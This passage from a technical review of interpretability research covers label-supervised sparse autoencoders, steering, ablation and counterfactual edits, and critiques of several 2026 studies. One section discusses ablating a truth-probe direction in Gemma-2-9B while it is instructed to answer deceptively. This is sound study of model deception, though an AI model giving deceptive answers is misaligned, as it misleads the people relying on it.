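$$-\frac{s_c}{\tau} + \log \sum_{c'} e^{\,s_{c'}/\tau}$$

which falls when the true class has a higher score than the others. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. The gradient changes both *M* and the encoder, so the labels affect which latents become active as well as how the matrix describes them.

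The next table compares two versions of ClasSAE with two ordinary SAEs and a control trained on shuffled labels. The two ClasSAE versions differ only in how the gradient passes through the selection of latents. For the ordinary SAEs, the researchers computed a matrix after training. "Consistency" is the average cosine similarity between a latent's classes according to the training images and its classes according to new images. The last two columns show how specifically removing 20 or 600 latents erases a class.

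| SAE | Variance explained | Consistency | Classification accuracy | Erasure, 20 latents | Erasure, 600 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.410 | 0.002 | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.899 | 0.555 | 0.760 | 0.428 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE | 0.934 | 0.822 | 0.750 | 0.082 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 0.910 | 0.847 | 0.789 | 0.064 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.453 | 0.052 |

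BatchTopK selects active latents in the same way as ClasSAE, so it is the closest comparison for reconstruction. Adding labels raised the unexplained variance from 2.7% to 6.6%. Shuffled labels caused no such increase, so it came from the class information and not from the added components.

Training with labels improved consistency most clearly. In classification, the standard SAE, trained without labels, did slightly better than the first version of ClasSAE and only three percentage points worse than the Hard version. Erasure with 20 latents was much worse with ClasSAE because it spreads each class over many latents. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants a single direction, even though the dictionary as a whole separates the classes better.

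### What happens to unlabelled variables

Because a dictionary has a limited number of latents, the added term can displace unlabelled variables. We can calculate this effect in the earlier prize-size example, where the activations were $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = y + s/3$. Here *s* is the prize size, with variance 9, and *y* is the target, with variance 1. Suppose a dictionary has only one linear latent, and we train it to reconstruct the activations and to predict *y*, with weight μ on the prediction term.

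| μ | Latent's correlation with *y* | Variance of the activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 92% |
| 9 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 9% |

Without labels, the latent is the first principal component and mostly tracks the prize, but with a large μ it tracks almost only the target. A second latent would remove this conflict, since two latents can represent both variables. The damage from the conflict therefore depends on how many latents can be active at once and how much other information the activations contain.

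ClasSAE's score has a version of this problem. Suppose a quarter of an image's active latents represent the lighting, which is unrelated to the class. If *M* assigns them to no class, the true class can score at most 0.75. If it assigns them equally to all classes, they raise every score by the same amount and don't affect the loss. Either way, they take up part of the selection that could have gone to class-specific latents, so the added loss discourages them while the reconstruction term favours keeping them.

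Every latent in ClasSAE's dictionary was active on at least one test image, compared with 71% for BatchTopK. Stępień and colleagues suggest this is because the matrix assigns every latent to a class. Reconstruction got worse, though, so using more of the dictionary does not mean that it represents more of what was in the activations. Stępień and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised case with a fixed encoder, rarely active latents would lose their class assignments altogether. They didn't see this happen in practice and are unsure why.

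Neither study directly measures how well the dictionary represents variables outside the labels. Stępień and colleagues could train on 900 of the 1,000 classes and check whether latents for the other 100 are as good as those of an ordinary SAE. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the natural variable to test is colour, which the agent sees but never needs under these two rules. Tan and colleagues report how well their latents cover shapes and buckets, but not colour.

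## Intervention experiments on directions found with a target

Intervention experiments test whether a network uses a direction that predicts its behaviour. How much the result shows depends on what the researchers changed and what they compared it with.

### Steering, ablation and counterfactual edits

Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector *v* to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation subtracts whatever the activation contains along a direction. For a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1, this is

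$$h' = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

A counterfactual edit sets the target variable to a chosen value $y^*$, so the size of the change depends on the activation's current value. If $w \cdot h$ reads out the target and *a* is its encoding pattern, one such edit is

$$h' = h + \frac{y^* - w \cdot h}{w \cdot a}\; a$$

Afterwards the read-out gives exactly $y^*$.

The difference between read-out weights and encoding pattern matters for ablation too. In the prize-size example, the activation was (*s*, *y* + *s*/3) and the read-out weights were (−1/3, 1). Ablating the weights leaves (1, 1/3) multiplied by *s* + 0.3*y*, which still contains a little of the target. Ablating the pattern (0, 1) leaves (*s*, 0), which removes *y* but also removes the prize size from the second entry. The edit formula with $y^* = 0$ gives (*s*, *s*/3), which removes only the target.

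In a layer with thousands of entries, ablating a probe's weights can leave much more of the target in the activations, because the weights and the pattern may be nearly at right angles. If their cosine is 0.1, the ablation leaves 99% of the squared covariance between the activations and the target. So if ablating the weights changes nothing, the network may still use the variable. Concept erasure methods such as LEACE avoid this problem. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) explains that these methods reduce the covariance to zero, so no linear read-out can recover the target.

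### Sufficient or necessary

Steering adds a direction to test whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour where that behaviour would not otherwise occur. Ablation removes the direction to test whether it is necessary for the behaviour.

A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a model gambles whenever it represents either a large prize or a recent loss. Adding either direction makes it gamble, so each is sufficient. But when both are present, removing one changes nothing, so neither is necessary. If the model instead gambles only when both are present, each direction is necessary and neither is sufficient.

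Even a clear effect doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction in this way. Steering can push activations to values that never occur in practice. In the last layer, adding the direction that separates the scores for "A" and "B" will change the answer regardless of what the model represents about risk. Ablation can change behaviour by breaking something else, as may have happened in the alchemy game, where most moves became invalid without the uncertainty latent.

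### Matched random directions

Random directions show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network at all. For steering, the researcher should give the random vector the same length as the real one and add it at the same layer and tokens. If they tried many layers and strengths and kept the best, they should run the same search for every random vector. With 19 random vectors, a real vector that is no better than random will still have the largest effect one time in 20.

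Random controls are harder to match for ablation. In a layer with 4,096 entries, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the variance on average. If the target direction accounts for 1%, ablating it removes about 40 times as much variance as ablating a random one. A fairer control would use random directions whose projections have about the same variance as the target's.

### A subspace shared by two kinds of proof

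*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026) used CCA to find what a language model's activations have in common when it reads the same proof in English and in logical notation. Many of the reasoning problems were set in automatically generated fictional worlds. For example, the model might be told that all flurps are red, all red things are warm and Mip is a flurp, and then have to decide whether Mip is warm.

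The reference matrix here contains activations as well, so the target is the model's own response to the symbolic proof and not a measured behaviour. For 1,000 problems, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each proof, which gave one row per problem in each table. They reduced both tables with PCA, keeping 98% of the variance, and ran CCA with 32 components. The English-side weights span a 32-dimensional subspace. Let *P* be the matrix that projects an activation onto it. While the model wrote out its reasoning, they changed each activation at one layer to

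$$h' = h + \lambda\,\|h\|\,\frac{P h}{\|P h\|}$$

The added vector always has length λ‖*h*‖, but its direction depends on the activation. The method therefore amplifies whatever the activation already contains in the subspace. The researchers used separate problems to choose the layer and a λ between 0.02 and 0.14.

Steering improved accuracy in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 11.0 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 75.4% on 500 problems about fictional worlds. The smallest gains amount to only eight problems and could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to produce gains in all 20 combinations. Putting three worked examples in the prompt helped more than steering in 11 of the 20 combinations and less in 8.

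On the fictional worlds, random directions gave Llama-3.1-8B no consistent gain and often lowered accuracy, while a negative λ lowered it sharply. This is good evidence that the gain from the CCA directions was not a general effect of disturbing the activations. A stricter control would use the subspace spanned by the 32 leading principal components of the English proofs, to test whether CCA did more than find high-variance directions. The subspace's dimension also mattered. With the same layer and λ, 16 components gave 73.0% and 64 gave 71.0%, which is almost no improvement.

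It is less clear that the subspace represents logic. CCA can only find what varies between problems, and all of these problems were five-step deductions. The names and properties varied much more than the form of the argument, and they appear in both versions of a proof. Tokens for individuals and concepts had the largest share of their activation inside the subspace, ahead of negations and quantifiers.

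But names can't be the whole explanation, because a subspace fitted on 5,000 fictional problems also improved Llama-3.1-8B's performance on reading questions from civil service exams, by 3.0 points in one format and 4.4 in another. Accuracy on a test of common sense barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%.

Some of the gain may come from preventing loops. In one example, the unsteered model kept repeating that it could not conclude anything and then answered wrongly. On problems the model had got wrong, steering shortened the reasoning by almost ten lines on average, and answers that didn't arrive within 1,024 tokens counted as wrong. Comparing only the problems that the model finishes both with and without steering would show how much of the improvement comes from better deduction.

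The intervention experiments test sufficiency. Fang and colleagues also found that answers were more likely to be correct when a larger share of activation lay in the subspace, but that share predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.65. Neither the interventions nor this correlation shows that the model needs the subspace to reason.

### Vectors for risk preference

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is closer to the gambling example because its target comes from the model's own choices. Every gamble could pay \$0, \$50 or \$100, and the gambles differed only in the probabilities of those payouts. Gemma-2-9B chose between two gambles. The researchers then kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a new random one, and asked again without showing the model its earlier choices.

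This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by moving step by step. Let π(*z*) be a positive number for how much the model likes gamble *z*. The method assumes that the model prefers a new gamble *z′* to the current one with probability

$$A(z', z) = \frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z) + \pi(z')}$$

Then π(*z*)*A*(*z′*, *z*) stays the same if we swap *z* and *z′*. In the long run, the chain therefore moves from one gamble to the other as often as it moves back, and it visits each in proportion to π. If π is three times as high for one gamble as for another, the model picks the first 75% of the time in a direct comparison, and the chain visits it three times as often. The sequence of winners gives a graded measure of preference, provided the model's choices follow the assumed rule.

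The researchers smoothed the results into a preference score for every gamble. They recorded activations while the model answered, in one word, how much a gamble appealed to it. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero, to predict the scores from the activations, and used its coefficients as the steering vector. For comparison, they used the same regression to predict the highest price the model said it would pay for each gamble. A third vector was the difference in means between words such as "danger" and "gamble" and words such as "safety" and "caution".

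They then tested four choices between a gamble and a sure amount, such as an 80% chance of \$4,000 against \$3,000 for certain. They measured the effect as the average probability of choosing the gamble under the strongest positive steering minus the average under the strongest negative steering. Both regression vectors shifted the choices in the intended direction, but the word vector had little effect. The vectors also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real activities were. With positive steering, the model described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than other theft.

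This worked even though the vectors consist of read-out weights, which were the worst at steering in AxBench. However, the study has no random-direction control. The researchers picked the best layer for each vector using the same four choices on which they reported results, so a random vector might also have looked effective after a search through that many layers. The word vector had the same length and went through the same search, which counts in favour of the regression vectors, but it is only one comparison.

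The order of the options matters here too, because the vector may partly favour the letter A instead of the gamble. The example prompt lists the gamble as option A, and the paper doesn't describe swapping the options in this test. The concern is stronger because the best layer for the choices was 39, close to the output.

Even with these controls, the vector might not represent an appetite for risk. The target measures how much the model likes a gamble overall, and a certain \$100 is presumably the most attractive option even though it carries no risk. A vector fitted to this target could instead make whatever the prompt offers seem more valuable. Regressing expected value out of the preference scores first would give a target that better isolates attitude to risk.

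The smaller Gemma-2-2B chose the gamble with 100% probability in all four cases, and no vector changed this. The researchers call this a ceiling effect, which explains why positive steering couldn't raise the rate, but not why negative steering failed to lower it. The preference may have been too strong for the vectors to overcome.

### Editing a verb's preference

Zhou and colleagues tested a graded variable, verb bias, by setting it to new values. English allows both "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her", and verb bias is how strongly a verb favours one structure over the other. The researchers measured it from the probabilities a language model gives to the two versions, where 1 means a complete preference for the version with "to".

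People and language models also tend to repeat a structure they have just read. To capture this, the researchers gave Llama-2-13B several sentences with the same verb and structure and recorded the activation at the last verb. They averaged ten such activations into a vector and added it at the verb of a new sentence with no earlier context. From layer 15 of 40 onwards, vectors from sentences with "to" made that structure more likely for all 22 verbs tested, and vectors from the other structure made it less likely. At layer 10, both kinds of vector often shifted the model towards the same structure.

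The researchers then asked whether the bias of the original verb influenced the new sentence. They reduced 2,200 vectors to 50 principal components, scaled each to variance 1 and fitted a regression that predicted verb bias. With fitted weights β, the smallest change that moves the prediction from $\hat{\eta}$ to $\eta^*$ is

$$\Delta z = \frac{\eta^* - \hat{\eta}}{\|\beta\|^2}\;\beta$$

The components are uncorrelated and scaled to equal variance, so the read-out weights are parallel to the encoding pattern. Converting the edit back to the original units multiplies each component by its standard deviation, so the edit follows the encoding pattern of the activations. The researchers changed only the five components with the largest weights, but changing one component or all of them gave similar results.

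Without edits, a verb with a stronger preference for "to" shifted the new sentence further towards "to". When the researchers replaced each bias *b* with 1 − *b*, this relationship reversed. When they set every verb's bias to the same extreme value, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. A general disturbance would be unlikely to reverse the order of 22 verbs, so this design provides some of the protection of a random control.

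A regression on 50 components could fit any numbers assigned to the 22 verbs. The researchers therefore fitted the read-out on 21 verbs and predicted the remaining one, repeating this for each verb. From around layer 10, the predicted order had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true order, so the read-out captured something more general than the identities of the verbs.

The result for error signals is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues had previously found that surprising sentences in the prompt have a stronger influence, as expected if the model adapts in proportion to its prediction error. A sentence with "to" should then have more effect when its verb normally avoids that structure. With the extracted vectors, however, verbs that favoured "to" had the larger effect.

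Yet a read-out could recover an error signal, *b* − *s*, from the vectors, where *s* is 1 for a sentence with "to" and 0 otherwise. The correlation on unseen verbs reached 0.91. Editing this signal also changed the model's preferences from layer 15 onwards. The researchers conclude that the information is present and can affect the output, but that simply adding the vector does not produce error-driven behaviour.

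This may need less explanation than it seems to. The vectors contain both *b* and *s*, so a linear read-out can compute the difference itself, as with the expected values of two gambles. The difference also depends mostly on *s*, because it is negative for every sentence with "to" and positive for every other sentence. If each combination of verb and structure counts as one data point, a read-out based only on structure would have an average rank correlation of about 0.75. Editing the error signal therefore largely edits the structure. This would also explain why the edit starts to work at layer 15, where the unedited vectors begin to transfer structure reliably.

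### Removing a truth direction

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for whether a statement is true. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and recorded activations at layer 20, just before the model wrote "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

Removing the probe's direction entirely flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. The direction therefore affects behaviour, despite the paper's title, but it was not necessary for the model's answers to most statements.

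The researchers ranked the SAE latents in two ways to find which ones carried this effect. A latent with value $f_i$ and direction $d_i$ contributes $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the probe's output. The first ranking used only the alignment $|w \cdot d_i|$ and ignored how active the latent was. The second used the gradient, which is how quickly the difference between the scores for "True" and "False" changes with the latent's value. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

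They then ablated sets of 16 latents out of 16,384.

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Latents that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Latents high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| Latents with the highest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random latents | 0.7% |

The 17.6% and 5.4% figures come from a parallel run in which ablating the most aligned latents flipped 6.1% of answers. The model answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations did not simply leave it unable to answer.

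Alignment alone poorly predicted which latents affected the model's answers. The 16 most aligned latents changed the probe's output about three times as much as the latents high in both rankings, but flipped only about half as many answers. They accounted for more of the activation's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%), so a smaller disturbance can't explain why they flipped fewer answers.

The row with 17.6% limits what we can conclude from this. The researchers selected those latents to reproduce the probe's output, taking their activity into account, and did not use the model's answers. Removing them changed the probe's output the most and flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. The probe therefore did contain the information needed to find influential latents, but the shortcut of selecting latents by angle, without considering their activity, failed.

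The random latents are a weak control because most of the 16 were probably inactive, so removing them would have done nothing. A better control would be random latents that are active and make up a similar share of the activation. The latents that ranked high in both rankings also had a smaller advantage when the researchers chose them on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. They then flipped 12.2%, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of latents that ranked high only for alignment.

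The flips also did not make the model more honest. In a test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True", while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents may therefore represent a tendency to write "True". To distinguish this tendency from a representation of the statement's truth, one could repeat the test with different answer words, such as "correct" and "incorrect", or ask the model whether the statement is false.

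### Probe directions in a puzzle solver

Rodrigues and Kang (2026) report a more complete dissociation in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. Their network has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a slow and a fast internal state. They studied it on Sudoku, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

Linear probes could read many task variables from these states. In Sudoku, they detected whether a cell violated the rule for its row, column or box with about 88% accuracy, though that figure is hard to judge without knowing how common violations were. Removing the probes' directions on Sudoku and mazes had a small effect, similar to that of removing random directions. But setting the whole slow state to zero throughout the Sudoku calculation reduced cell accuracy by 19.3 percentage points.

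This result doesn't rule out that the network uses the variables. The researchers ablated the probe's weights, which can leave most of the target in the activations. The network also receives the puzzle again at every update, so it could rebuild some of what they removed. Erasing all covariance with the target after every update would be a stronger test of necessity.

The mazes give better evidence that decodability and influence can differ. Either state could be used to predict whether the final path would be valid, with 95.7% accuracy for the slow state and 92.1% for the fast one. The researchers then replaced one state with the corresponding state from another maze. From the fourth update onwards, replacing the fast state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last update. Because the researchers replaced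 whole states, this comparison doesn't depend on choosing the right direction.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained SAEs, then removed either the 50 latents with the largest activations or 50 random ones. The table shows the resulting changes in performance, in percentage points.

| Task and measure | Top 50 latents | Random 50 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
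| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

They conclude that the computation is spread over the latent space, but reconstruction error could be a simpler explanation. They replaced the state with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the selected latents, and compared the result with the untouched network, so both columns include that error. In a Sudoku network trained with a different gradient method, accuracy fell by 29.64 and 29.63 points. These drops are so similar that reconstruction error may well account for nearly all of both. Comparing both results with a reconstruction that keeps every latent would settle this. Tiwari and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting only the selected latents' contributions from the original activation.

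The ranking may also explain the result, because a latent can be very active but have little effect on the answer. Another ranking might still find a small set of influential latents.

### Does behaviour single out one vector?

If a network's output depends only on the first of two activation entries, the steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect on it, so no behavioural test can show which one represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this is normal in language models.

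For a small enough push, the scores for the next token change approximately linearly:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha\, J(x)\, v$$

For prompt $x$, $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If a nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ doesn't change its effect, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$.

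The argument assumes that the network is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output. These assumptions are mild, but they don't guarantee that $v_0$ exists. The matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every activation entry, so it has far more rows than columns and need not map any nonzero vector to exactly zero. The paper relies on evidence that many directions have very small effects, which makes vectors only nearly equivalent.

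The matrix also changes with the prompt, but the proof treats it as the same for all prompts. If one prompt's output does not depend on the first entry and another's does not depend on the second, no single vector leaves both outputs unchanged. Equivalence on every prompt is therefore a much stronger claim than equivalence on one.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and sentiment. The researchers added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and scored the generated text with automatic classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in scores was between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, which they considered negligible. But in a test with varied prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

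The next-token scores look much less equivalent. Adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector moved these scores 85% to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. The outputs therefore changed considerably, in ways that the trait classifiers mostly did not detect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further than adding a random one did. The ratio of the movement from adding to the movement from replacing ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. But simple geometry predicts a ratio below 1. Adding a random vector *r* changes the activation by *r*, while replacing *v* with *r* changes it by *r* − *v*, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long if the two vectors are equally long and at right angles. If the two vectors also had equally strong and unrelated effects on the output, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2}$,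 or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

The experiments show that different vectors can produce similar scores for one trait, but not that the vectors are interchangeable for the model. The similar scores are still a serious problem for interpreting a vector. For example, Zhu and colleagues found two regression vectors that both shifted risky choices, but the correlation between them was only 0.64 in layer 41 and was −0.63 in layer 1.

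Additional requirements can narrow the choice of vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest sparsity, independence between concepts or consistent effects across different settings, but they don't test whether any of these would identify a unique vector. One could also take the shortest vector that produces a given effect, which removes any component that doesn't affect the output, but the result would depend on the units of the activations. Zhou and colleagues restrict their edits to the leading principal components so that edited vectors stay close to ones that occur naturally.

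When a direction is found with a target, the activations constrain the choice of vector. The encoding pattern describes how the activations shift with the target. Adding an arbitrary $v_0$ to a vector that matches this pattern would spoil the match, even if it didn't change the output. The pattern depends on how the researcher chose the prompts, but a vector that matches it and also changes the behaviour has more support than one that only changes the behaviour.

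### What predicts unreliable steering

Steering can work on average but fail on many individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studies vectors computed as the difference in mean activations between examples with and without a behaviour, and links their reliability to two properties that researchers can measure before steering. Steering is more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs of examples point in similar directions. It is also more reliable when the two groups of activations are well separated along the steering vector.

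A short calculation shows why agreement between the pairs matters. Take *n* difference vectors of length 1 whose average cosine with one another is *c*. Their mean has the length

$$\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}$$

and this is also the average cosine between the mean and a single difference. With 50 pairs and *c* = 0.8, it is 0.90, so the vector is close to what each pair requires. With *c* = 0.1, it is only 0.34. The steering vector then differs greatly from the change that any particular prompt would need.

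Low agreement may mean that no single direction represents the behaviour. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero, so no fixed vector can represent "one day later", even though each step turns by the same angle. A counterfactual edit in the plane of the circle could still work.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Using the same kind of vector, Zhu and colleagues changed risky choices most effectively in layer 39 and ratings of risky activities most effectively in layer 8. A vector that fails in one layer may therefore work in another, so the search over layers needs its own data.

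A larger intervention can have a smaller effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more of the latents that ranked high on both lists, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 latents and then fell to 10% at 126. The last latents removed had pushed the answer the other way, so removing them cancelled part of the effect.

The model's initial preference also affects whether an answer flips, because the intervention must be large enough to reverse the difference between two scores. In the same study, ablating 16 latents flipped 24% of the answers about Spanish translations and none of those about which class an animal belongs to. The researchers suggest that the model's initial preference was too strong on the animal questions. Reporting the change in the score difference along with the flips would distinguish an intervention that had no effect from one that was too weak to flip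 the answer.
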